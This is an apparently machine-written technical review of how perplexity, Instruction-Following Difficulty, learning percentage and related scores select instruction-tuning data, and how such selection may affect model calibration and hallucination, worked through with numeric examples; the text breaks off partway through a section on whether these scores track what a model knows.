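# Selecting instruction-tuning data by perplexity and instruction difficulty: effects on confidence and hallucination

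## Background: likelihood, confidence and hallucination

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches a pretrained language model to answer requests. The pretrained model, or base model, has learned to continue text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it on pairs of an instruction and a response, such as a request for a summary and a good summary. (Supervised fine-tuning is the broader term for this kind of training on any sort of data.) Public instruction datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and researchers have built automatic filters that keep only a small part of such a dataset. Several widely used filters rank the pairs by likelihood, meaning the probability a language model assigns to the response. These filters are meant to get better answers from less training, but they may also change how often the tuned model makes false statements and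 how confident it is when it does.

### Training on a selected subset

Instruction tuning trains a model to predict responses to instructions. As Qin, Yang and colleagues explain in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of selection methods, software first splits each instruction-response pair into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the response, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the instruction and the response so far. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually comes next, summed over the response. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower that sum. The instruction tokens affect the loss only as context for predicting the response.

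Selection needs a function that scores each pair, a rule that uses the scores to choose a subset, and a cap on the subset's size. The simplest rule keeps the highest-scoring pairs, up to the cap. Other rules sample pairs with probability proportional to their scores, or keep pairs whose scores fall between two percentiles. The share of pairs kept is the selection budget, often 5 to 15 percent.

In *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point to LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen training examples that was enough to produce a capable instruction-following model. They take this to suggest that a model acquires its knowledge of the world in pretraining and needs only a little good data afterwards. Alpaca, a standard dataset of 52,002 instruction-response pairs, is much larger, but an earlier OpenAI model generated its text and its quality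 is uncertain. Choosing good pairs by hand is expensive and introduces the chooser's biases, so researchers have developed automatic scores. One of these, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), compares how hard a response is to predict with and without the instruction. The survey reports that a model trained on about 5 percent of the Alpaca data, selected using IFD, clearly outperformed the original Alpaca model.

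Qin and colleagues say that selection should reduce noise from mislabelled or mismatched pairs, better balance common easy examples with rare hard ones, and speed up training, but they do not list calibration as a goal.

### Likelihood and perplexity

Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.0625. Products shrink as texts get longer, so comparisons between responses use an average instead. The negative log-likelihood is minus the log of the probability, averaged over the tokens:

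$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25 + \ln 0.5) \approx 0.924$$

Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here $e^{0.924} \approx 2.52$. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the minimum. Some texts use base-2 logarithms and powers of two instead of natural logarithms and powers of *e*, which gives the same perplexity.

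Perplexity began as a way to grade models. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of university lecture notes, describes computing each model's perplexity on the same test text and preferring the model with the lowest. A data filter instead uses one model, the filter model, to compare different texts. The filter model may be the target model, which developers will train on the selected data, or a much smaller one. A low perplexity then means that the filter model assigns the wording a high probability, a property best called likelihood familiarity. This is not clearly a virtue, since trite responses can be as familiar as clear, conventional ones.

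Perplexity is also closely tied to the training loss. For responses of the same length, ranking by the target model's perplexity on the response given the instruction is the same as ranking by loss at the start of training.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. If two models are both right 90 percent of the time but only one has lower confidence in its errors, that one is more useful.

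The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 45 of the 60 are right, the accuracy in that bin is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If 26 of the 40 are right, the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the larger bin and slightly underconfident in the smaller one, but the ECE doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the sign of each gap.

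ECE has two more serious limitations. Its value depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and it can be zero even when confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gave every one of these 100 answers a confidence of 0.71, its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore add a second measure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and a constant guess does not minimise it when better information is available. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures only ranking, so inflating all confidences equally does not change it.

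Better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo and colleagues (2017) found that miscalibration in the networks of the time could worsen even as classification error fell. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, report a similar pattern after pretraining. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) damage this calibration even where accuracy improves. Any effect of data selection on calibration is therefore in addition to the harm that instruction tuning already tends to cause.

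### Three kinds of confidence

All of these metrics need a confidence number for each answer, and researchers obtain one in three main ways.

Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer, often as their geometric mean. In the three-token example, this mean is 0.397, the reciprocal of the perplexity of 2.52. A perplexity filter and a calibration study may therefore compute the same quantity, but the filter uses a response that somebody else wrote, while the calibration study uses the model's own answer after training. This shared calculation makes it plausible that selection affects confidence, but it does not show whether selection raises or lowers it.

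Token confidence also depends heavily on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets, holding each answer and its grade fixed and changing only the text before the answer. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, while with the original prompt they looked overconfident in all 20. A claim that a training method makes token probabilities overconfident therefore means little unless we know which prompt came before the answer.

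Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from agreement among its sampled answers, without reading probabilities. They ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the most common answer appears. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), 6 matching answers out of 10 give a confidence of 0.6. For open questions, where one answer can be worded in several ways, the study used a language model to group the answers by meaning before counting them. But *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out that consistency does not guarantee correctness; a model that repeats the same mistake in all ten samples still gets a confidence of 1.0.

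The third kind is confidence stated in words, as in "I am 80% sure". It is what users see, along with cues such as hedging or a refusal to answer. In small models it can be nearly uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a figure near the maximum more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. Published comparisons disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated. Kim and Kang show that changing the prompt alone can change which is better, as it did by ECE in 8 of their 20 combinations.

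### Hallucination and factual precision

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. The hallucinations discussed here are mostly false statements about the world, such as a wrong birthplace or an invented film credit, rather than statements that depart from a document the user supplied.

Short answers are easy to mark right or wrong, but longer ones mix true and false claims, often within one sentence. The standard tool for scoring longer answers is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen source. A text's factual precision is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the results against Wikipedia. ChatGPT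 at the time scored 58 percent, and its precision fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the subjects became more obscure.

Those figures are old, but the design of the measure still matters when comparing filters. FActScore weights every claim equally and excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. It measures precision, not how much true information an answer omits. A model that writes 10 claims, 8 of them true, scores 0.8, while one that writes 30 claims, 21 of them true, scores only 0.7 despite giving the reader far more true information. Min and colleagues also found that claims late in a text are less often true than early ones. Filtering that only made a model's answers shorter could therefore raise its factual precision without improving its knowledge.

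Some researchers define hallucination more narrowly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition isolates the damage done by fine-tuning and leaves out false claims that the model would have made anyway, which FActScore counts.

Neither measure shows how well a model is calibrated. A model that is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but hallucinates often, while one that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 1.0 is overconfident but seldom wrong. A change in the training data can therefore improve calibration while making hallucination more frequent, or the reverse.

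### Known facts and probable wording

To study how training data affect hallucination, researchers need to establish which facts the base model already has. The most widely used method is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman and colleagues introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). It works by repeated questioning. The researchers put a factual question to the model behind four solved examples, and do so with ten different sets of examples. Each time they take the model's greedy answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and 16 more answers drawn at random from its distribution. The pattern of right answers fixes the label:

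| Label | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any result |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any result |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | right at least once |
| Unknown | never right | never right |

The labels depend on both the fact and the model, so a fact that is Unknown to one model may be HighlyKnown to a larger one. Labelling also takes a lot of computation. Each fact requires 170 answers, or about 8.8 million for a dataset the size of Alpaca, while a perplexity filter needs only one pass over each response. SliCK also handles only short questions with checkable answers, whereas the facts in instruction data are embedded in longer prose. To address this, Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to flag which of 15,000 Alpaca examples contained factual knowledge. They then generated short questions from the flagged examples and applied SliCK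 to those questions.

Likelihood is an unreliable substitute for knowledge, though it is much easier to measure. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in a response carry no fact. Suppose a 30-token answer in stock phrasing has 28 tokens with a probability of 0.9 and two tokens, a date the model has never learned, with a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.5. Another 30-token answer states a fact the model knows well but in an odd style, so each token has a probability of 0.4 and the perplexity is 2.5. A perplexity filter would rank the answer with the unknown date as more familiar.

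Under tightly controlled conditions, likelihood can indicate what a model knows. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold on negative log-likelihood to predict SliCK-style knowledge labels during training, with an accuracy of about 99 percent on multiple-choice questions and about 84 percent on open-ended ones. The model first had to adapt to the style and format of the answers, because differences in style otherwise obscured the signal. Raw instruction data lacks a uniform style and format because it mixes essays, recipes and code.

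The filters sort examples by scores based on likelihood, while research on factual errors mostly sorts them by whether the model already knows the facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts makes a model more prone to hallucinate, and Wang, Shi and colleagues found that training on known facts makes it overconfident. If likelihood closely tracked knowledge, a filter that keeps easy examples would reduce false statements but worsen calibration, and a filter that keeps hard ones would do the reverse. The filters' designers aimed only at quality and cost, which leaves open whether selection by perplexity or IFD forces this trade-off.

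## How the selection scores work and which examples they prefer

All of these filters use the likelihood of a response, but in different ways, so one filter may keep an example that another discards. IFD combines two likelihoods, and researchers have published it in two forms that can rank the same examples in opposite order.

### The self-guided pipeline

IFD first appeared as one step in a longer procedure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, designed a pipeline in which the target model scores its own training data, with no help from a stronger model such as ChatGPT. It runs as follows:

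1. The base model processes every instruction in the dataset. The researchers average its final-layer internal vectors over the words of each instruction, which gives one vector per instruction.
2. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts these vectors into 100 groups of similar instructions. The researchers draw 10 examples from each group, 1,000 in all.
3. They train the base model on those 1,000 examples for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. The result, which they call the pre-experienced model, is the filter model.
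4. The filter model computes the loss on every response in the full dataset twice, once with the instruction in front of it and once without. IFD is the loss with the instruction divided by the loss without it.
5. The researchers discard every pair with an IFD above 1, rank the rest, and keep the highest scores. They tried budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. The pairs they keep are the training data for the final model.

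The brief training in step 3 gives the base model practice in following instructions. Without it, the model's loss when given an instruction may be a poor measure of how hard that instruction is. Li and colleagues tested how much of this training was necessary. Selection worked worst when the base model did the scoring without this training, improved clearly with 300 training examples, and did not improve further with more. Choosing the 1,000 training examples at random, or by a first IFD ranking from the base model, gave results comparable to clustering. For their later experiments on LLaMA 2 models, they skipped this training and scored the data with the base model, using a chat-style prompt.

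The main idea is to divide by the loss on the response alone (step 4), which partly removes the difficulty of the text itself. Without this division, an easy instruction can look hard because its response is an unlikely piece of text whatever the question was. Li and colleagues argue that the plain loss was a reasonable measure of difficulty when models had to learn both facts and tasks during fine-tuning, but that current models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and only have to learn to follow instructions.

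Extra context normally makes a text easier to predict. A score above 1 means the instruction makes the response harder to predict, so Li and colleagues take the two to be mismatched and exclude the example.

### Two formulas under one name

Let *x* be the instruction, *y* the response and *T* the number of tokens in the response. Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the response with the instruction in context, and $L(y)$ the same average without it. The 2023 formula is a ratio of losses:

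$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

The following year, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, wrote IFD as a ratio of perplexities:

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{ppl}} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} = \frac{e^{L(y \mid x)}}{e^{L(y)}}$$

They also replaced the pre-experienced model with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, which ranked examples in largely the same order as a much larger model. They still kept the examples with the highest scores below 1.

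*Superfiltering* credits the score to the 2023 paper and describes it as a comparison of losses or perplexities, as if the choice made no difference. For the cut-off it makes none. Both ratios equal 1 exactly when the two losses are equal, so with the same filter model they discard the same pairs. The ranking of the remaining pairs can differ, as two invented examples show:

| Example | Loss with instruction | Loss without | Loss ratio | Perplexity ratio |
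|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| B | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

A filter that could keep only one of these pairs would keep B if it used the loss ratio and A if it used the perplexity ratio. The instruction lowers the loss by half in A, from 1.0 to 0.5, and by a quarter in B, from 3.2 to 2.4, so it helps less in B in proportion to the original loss. In absolute terms it helps more in B, where the loss falls by 0.8, compared with 0.5 in A.

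Taking the logarithm of the perplexity ratio shows what it measures. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, rewrite the score as a sum over tokens, and one more step turns that sum into a statement about the whole response:

$$\ln \mathrm{IFD}_{\text{ppl}} = L(y \mid x) - L(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr] = -\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

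Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it. The last logarithm compares the probability of the response with the instruction to its probability without it. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information, and it measures how much information the instruction gives about the response, as estimated by the filter model. The log of the perplexity ratio is therefore minus the information per token. Li and colleagues noted this connection in 2023 but did not give the equation. In A the instruction gives 0.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms), and in B it gives 0.8. Ranking examples from highest to lowest by this form of IFD is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest by information per token.

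The loss ratio uses the same information but divides it by the loss on the response alone. With *I* for the information per token,

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{loss}} = 1 - \frac{I}{L(y)}$$

The two forms would rank examples identically if every response in a dataset had the same standalone loss $L(y)$. Their rankings differ when standalone losses vary widely, as in a dataset that mixes stock phrases with unusual prose.

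The two forms of IFD also differ in how much they favor familiar or unfamiliar text. If the instruction gives the same information per token in two pairs, the perplexity ratio is the same for both, but the loss ratio is higher for the pair whose response is less likely on its own. Very predictable responses always get a fairly high perplexity ratio, because $L(y \mid x)$ cannot fall below zero and the ratio therefore cannot fall below $1/\mathrm{PPL}(y)$. For example, a response with a standalone perplexity of 1.25 has a perplexity ratio of at least 0.8 even if the instruction makes every token certain, whereas its loss ratio could be close to 0. How strongly a real selection favors either kind of text depends on the data, but a result obtained with one form may not hold for the other.

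### What a high IFD selects

Li and colleagues used a parser to extract the main verb and its object from each Alpaca instruction, then compared the examples that their 2023 IFD score ranked highest and lowest. In the top 5 percent, the most common pairs were "write story" (119 examples), "generate story" (98), "generate list" (66) and "explain concept" (48). In the bottom 5 percent, they were "rewrite sentence" (155), "edit sentence" (89) and "change sentence" (37). Li and colleagues conclude that IFD identifies instructions that call for creativity and deep understanding.

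The formula suggests a simpler explanation. An instruction to edit a sentence usually contains the sentence, so it supplies most of the response word for word. An instruction to write a story supplies a topic, which is just as clear from the story's first few lines. Length adds to the effect because the score uses the average information the instruction gives about each response token. Suppose two instructions each give 40 nats in total, one about a 20-token sentence and the other about a 400-token story. The sentence gets 2 nats per token and a perplexity ratio of 0.14, while the story gets 0.1 nats per token and a ratio of 0.90. An IFD filter would keep the story even though both instructions gave the same total information. A high IFD may therefore partly reflect a long, open-ended answer, though this doesn't make stories bad training data.

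Another problem is that the best scores are just below the cut-off of 1. The filter discards a pair that scores 1.001 as mismatched but puts a pair that scores 0.999 at the top of the list, although the instruction is almost irrelevant to the response in both. Fu and colleagues point out that if the instruction changed the log-probability of every token by only 0.01, the pair would score about 0.99 and look like excellent training data. They also found the score unstable. In one Alpaca example that asked for the average of four integers, replacing "average" with "mean" in the instruction made the IFD drop sharply.

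Fu and colleagues' remedy is token-selective IFD, or S-IFD. It uses the difference inside the sum above,

$$\Delta_t = \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

which is the change in a token's log-probability when the instruction is present. Many tokens barely change. After the words "famous scientist" and "Albert", a model will predict "Einstein" whatever the instruction was. In a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4, about 22 percent of response tokens had a $\Delta_t$ between −0.01 and 0.01 when GPT-2 did the scoring, and about 28 percent did with two larger, more recent models. S-IFD ranks all response tokens in the dataset by the size of $\Delta_t$, ignoring its sign, and keeps the top *k* percent. The score is then the usual perplexity ratio computed over the kept tokens only:

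$$\text{S-IFD}_k = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|K_y|}\sum_{t \in K_y}\Delta_t\Bigr)$$

where $K_y$ is the set of kept tokens in the response. Take a four-token response in which one token has a $\Delta_t$ of 2 and the others have 0. Its ordinary IFD is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. If only the first token survives, its S-IFD is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, and the pair no longer looks difficult.

To deal with the instability, T-SHIRT scores each pair many times, adding small random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens. It first shortlists more pairs than the final dataset will hold, choosing those with the highest average S-IFD across the noisy copies, then keeps the ones whose scores vary least.

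Discarding tokens solves only part of the problem. Fu and colleagues illustrate the score with *k* set to 75, which drops 25 percent of tokens. With GPT-2 as the filter model, 22 percent of tokens have a change of 0.01 or less, so the cut-off is probably only slightly above 0.01. A response whose tokens all changed by 0.05 would then keep every token and score 0.95.

### IFD in 2026

IFD is still used, sometimes in its original form. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use it to select training data for models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Their method, VeriSelector, starts from 27,532 pairs of a circuit description and its code. It follows the 2023 recipe closely, taking 10 examples from each of 100 clusters, scoring pairs by the ratio of losses, and removing those that score 1 or more. The brief training lasts three epochs instead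 of one.

Shen and colleagues add one step before IFD scoring and one after. Before scoring, GPT-4o writes a test for each piece of code, and only code that passes in simulation stays in the pool. IFD cannot filter out incorrect code, because a wrong answer on the right topic may well score below 1. After scoring, VeriSelector groups the remaining pairs by their text and the structure of their code, then selects the pairs with the highest IFD scores from each group, in proportion to the group's size.

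The grouping addresses a weakness that Li and colleagues found in 2023, which is that high-scoring Alpaca examples clustered together instead of spreading across the range of instructions. Shen and colleagues measured this effect for Verilog. With a budget of 20 percent, the original IFD method chose examples from only 78 of their 100 groups, while VeriSelector covers all 100 because it reserves a place for each. An IFD filter thus changes the mix of topics as well as the difficulty of the data, which makes it harder to attribute a later change in the model to difficulty alone.

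### Plain perplexity

The simplest score is $\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)$ alone, the perplexity of the response given the instruction. Keeping low-scoring examples favors responses to which the filter model assigns high probability. Keeping high-scoring examples favors surprising responses, which include both demanding answers and errors such as a response paired with the wrong instruction. Keeping the middle of the ranking excludes both extremes, along with any useful examples in them.

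Qin and colleagues describe two selection rules, fixed thresholds and percentile ranges, and either can implement any of these choices. Percentiles are safer when the filter model may change. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues found that perplexities for the same data differed greatly between models, while the order of the examples stayed fairly stable. A threshold set with GPT-2 would therefore select a different share of the data with LLaMA 2.

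Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) write in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* that perplexity selection typically involves first training the filter model on part of the dataset. Scoring then takes less compute than with IFD, which needs two passes over each response instead of one.

High perplexity and high IFD are both called difficulty, but they can favor different examples. One baseline in the 2023 paper keeps the responses with the highest loss given the instruction, which amounts to keeping those with the highest perplexity, and it did much worse than IFD. Two invented instruction-response pairs show how the scores can disagree. In the first, the response's loss is 0.19 with the instruction and 0.20 without it. Its perplexity is only 1.21, but both forms of IFD (the loss ratio and the perplexity ratio) are at least 0.95, so an IFD filter would probably keep this very predictable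 response. In the second, the losses are 3.0 and 5.0. The perplexity is 20, but the loss ratio is 0.60 and the perplexity ratio is 0.14, so an IFD filter would probably drop the response. Knowing that a filter selects difficult data is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will train on familiar wording.

### Learning percentage

Perplexity and IFD come from a model that stays fixed while it scores the data. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, instead measure how quickly a model learns each example. They train a model on the whole dataset, usually for three epochs, and record each example's perplexity before training ($P_0$), after the first epoch ($P_1$) and at the end ($P_n$). The learning percentage after one epoch is the share of the total drop in perplexity that has happened by then:

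$$\mathrm{LP}(1) = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0 - P_n}$$

An example's learning percentage is the share of its total fall in perplexity during training that comes in the first measured drop. If perplexity starts at 10 and falls to 4, then 3, then 2, the learning percentage is 6/8, or 0.75. If it falls from 10 to 8, then 5, then 2, the learning percentage is 0.25. Earlier research found that neural networks tend to learn easy examples first, so Mekala and colleagues treat the second example as harder and keep it. To preserve variety, they cluster the data (into 1,000 groups for Alpaca) and select the examples with the lowest learning percentages from each group. The scoring model can be the target model or a smaller one from the same family. In their experiments, a 350-million-parameter model could select data for a 13-billion-parameter one.

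The learning percentage filter favors examples that the model learns late in training, and these need not start with high perplexity. An example whose perplexity starts at 3.0 and falls to 2.9, then 2.5, then 2.0 has a learning percentage of 0.10, so the filter would keep it ahead of both examples above, even though its wording was familiar to the model from the start.

Computing LP(1) takes a full training run before the real one. To save time, Mekala and colleagues assume that every example ends training at about the same perplexity and drop $P_n$ from the formula:

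$$\mathrm{LP}_{\text{app}}(1) = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0} = 1 - \frac{P_1}{P_0}$$

This score needs only one epoch of training. It ranks roughly 77 to 82 percent of pairs of examples in the same order as the full score does (a Kendall correlation of 0.53 to 0.64). Despite the differences in ranking, models trained on either selection performed about equally well.

The approximate score, like the perplexity form of IFD, depends on a ratio of two perplexities for the same example, since keeping the lowest $\mathrm{LP}_{\text{app}}$ means keeping the highest $P_1/P_0$. IFD divides the perplexity with the instruction by the perplexity without it, while $P_1/P_0$ divides the perplexity after an epoch of training by the perplexity before it. Both filters keep the examples whose ratio stays closest to 1. But learning percentage has no equivalent of IFD's cut-off, so a mislabelled pair that the model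 never learns would rank among the most valuable.

A related score called learnability is meant to avoid this. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a developer trains the target model on the full dataset and measures how far the loss on each example falls from the start of training to the end. Examples that are uncertain but cannot be learned, such as noisy ones, show little improvement, so the score excludes them. An example that improves a great deal, but mostly in the last epoch, does well on both learnability and learning percentage. One that hardly improves may pass the learning-percentage filter but fail the learnability filter.

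### Choosing among responses to the same instruction

The scores described so far are mostly used to find hard examples. Other researchers recommend choosing responses to which the target model assigns high probability. The two recommendations are compatible because these researchers compare different responses to the same instruction, while IFD and learning percentage compare instruction-response pairs with different instructions.

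Much of the evidence for training on responses with high probability under the model comes from Ren, Wu and Liu's *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024). They started from the observation that models often learn reasoning tasks better from answers written by another language model than from answers written by people. The machine-written answers also had clearly lower perplexity under the model being trained. To separate wording from content, they had GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 answer each training question and then paraphrase the answer, which gave versions with the same meaning but different perplexity. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B on either 1,000 low-perplexity versions or 1,000 high-perplexity ones, using two mathematics datasets and one commonsense dataset.

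The low-perplexity versions gave higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of target model, answer writer and dataset, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. Mistral trained on GPT-4's algebra answers reached 30 percent with the low-perplexity set and 23 percent with the high-perplexity set, while Llama 2 trained on GPT-4's commonsense answers reached 65.5 percent with the low-perplexity set and 65.4 percent with the other. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity of style, but high-perplexity paraphrases may also just be clumsier, and this experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

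They proposed writing responses by having the target model answer first and GPT-4 then correct only the parts that are wrong. This keeps most of the target model's own wording.

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a selection rule, which they call GRAPE. Many public datasets reuse the same instructions with different responses. For each instruction *x*, GRAPE collects the available responses $y^1, y^2, \dots$, computes the probability of each under the target's base model, and keeps the most probable:

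$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{j}\; p(y^{j} \mid x)$$

The formula uses the probability of the whole response without dividing by length, so taken literally, it favors short responses. A 40-token response with an average token probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about 6 in 10 million, while a 100-token response with an average of 0.8 has a total of about 2 in 10 billion. The rule would select the short response, with a perplexity of 1.43, whereas a low-perplexity rule would select the long one, with a perplexity of 1.25.

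In one test, Zhang and colleagues used existing public datasets containing 350,400 instructions with about three responses each. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 on a set of benchmarks after training on the most probable responses, compared with 32.8 after training on randomly chosen ones. The datasets were curated, and in an earlier experiment on reasoning problems the researchers had removed wrong answers before ranking, so in both cases they were selecting from responses that were mostly good already.

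Training on even more likely solutions hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on solutions generated by an already trained copy of itself, which should have been about as familiar to it as possible. It scored 29.4 on average, compared with 36.8 when trained on the verified solutions in the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety.

GRAPE keeps every instruction, so it preserves the mix of topics and changes only the responses used for training. An IFD filter that keeps 5 percent of the instruction-response pairs does not change their wording. A developer could combine the methods by first selecting hard instructions and then choosing, for each one, the response to which the model assigns the highest probability.

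Perplexity may be a poor measure of familiarity. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, point out that it doesn't account for how close a response is in meaning to what the model would say in different words. Ideally, they would measure the average similarity in meaning between a candidate response and the model's own answers, which would reduce to the candidate's likelihood if only exact matches counted as similar. They also found that step-by-step or repetitive responses could have low perplexity even when the target model seldom wrote that way.

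The researchers instead use self-aligned perplexity. The target model first answers a small sample of questions. To score a candidate response to one question, the researchers include the model's own answer to the next sample question in the prompt as an example of style, then compute the candidate's perplexity given that prompt. The example makes candidates that depart from the model's usual style less likely, which raises their perplexity. Because the example answers a different question, it conveys style without giving away the content.

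Researchers use self-aligned perplexity to choose between ways of producing data, not to pick out single examples. They generate responses to a sample of 50 questions by each method, such as asking Claude for a direct answer or GPT-4o for a step-by-step one, and average the self-aligned perplexity for each. They then produce the full training set with the method that has the lowest average. In one case, with grade-school mathematics problems and a Mistral model, plain perplexity was lower for Claude's direct answers (1.96 against 2.09), while self-aligned perplexity was lower for step-by-step answers (2.26 against 2.45). The model trained on the step-by-step answers was more accurate (62.7 percent against 59.2). Averaged over all the tasks and models that Ren and colleagues tested in 2025, choosing by self-aligned perplexity beat always using the best single method by only 0.66 percentage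 points.

### The scores compared

In the table, *s* stands for the target model's own answer to a different question. "Likely" and "unlikely" describe the probability the filter model assigns to the wording of a response.

| Score | Formula and rule | Filter model | Which responses it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | $e^{L(y \mid x)}$; keep a low, middle or high band | Target model or a smaller one | Likely if low, unlikely if high |
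| IFD, loss ratio | $L(y \mid x)/L(y)$; keep the highest below 1 | Target model after brief training, or its base model | Those the instruction helps least in relative terms; at equal information, the less likely |
| IFD, perplexity ratio | $e^{L(y \mid x)-L(y)}$; keep the highest below 1 | GPT-2 in *Superfiltering* | Those with the least information per token from the instruction; can be likely or unlikely |
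| Token-selective IFD | $e^{-\text{mean of kept } \Delta_t}$; keep high and stable scores | GPT-2 or a larger model | As for the perplexity ratio, ignoring tokens the instruction barely affects |
| Learning percentage | $(P_0-P_1)/(P_0-P_n)$; keep the lowest in each cluster | Target model or a smaller relative, during training | Those learned late; can be likely or unlikely at the start |
| Likelihood fit (GRAPE) | $p(y \mid x)$; keep the highest for each instruction | Base model of the target | Likely |
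| Self-aligned perplexity | $e^{L(y \mid x, s)}$, averaged over a sample; use the method with the lowest average | Target model | Likely, given the model's own style |

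## Whether the scores measure what a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues warn that training a model on facts it does not know can lead to hallucination. Several filters keep responses that are hard for the model to predict, but they do not necessarily fill the training set with unknown facts, because such facts are usually not the main reason a long response is hard to predict.

### How little a few facts move the average

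A 200-token response with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.80 nats per token has a perplexity of 2.23. Suppose three of the tokens state a fact that the model has never learned, so that the loss on each rises from 0.8 to 6.0 nats (a probability of about 1 in 400). Those tokens add 15.6 nats in total, but the average over 200 tokens rises by only 0.078, and the perplexity rises to 2.41. If the model instead knows the fact but the response is in a less familiar style, which adds 0.2 nats to every token, the perplexity rises to 2.72. It would take about eight unknown fact tokens to raise the perplexity as much as this mild change of style.

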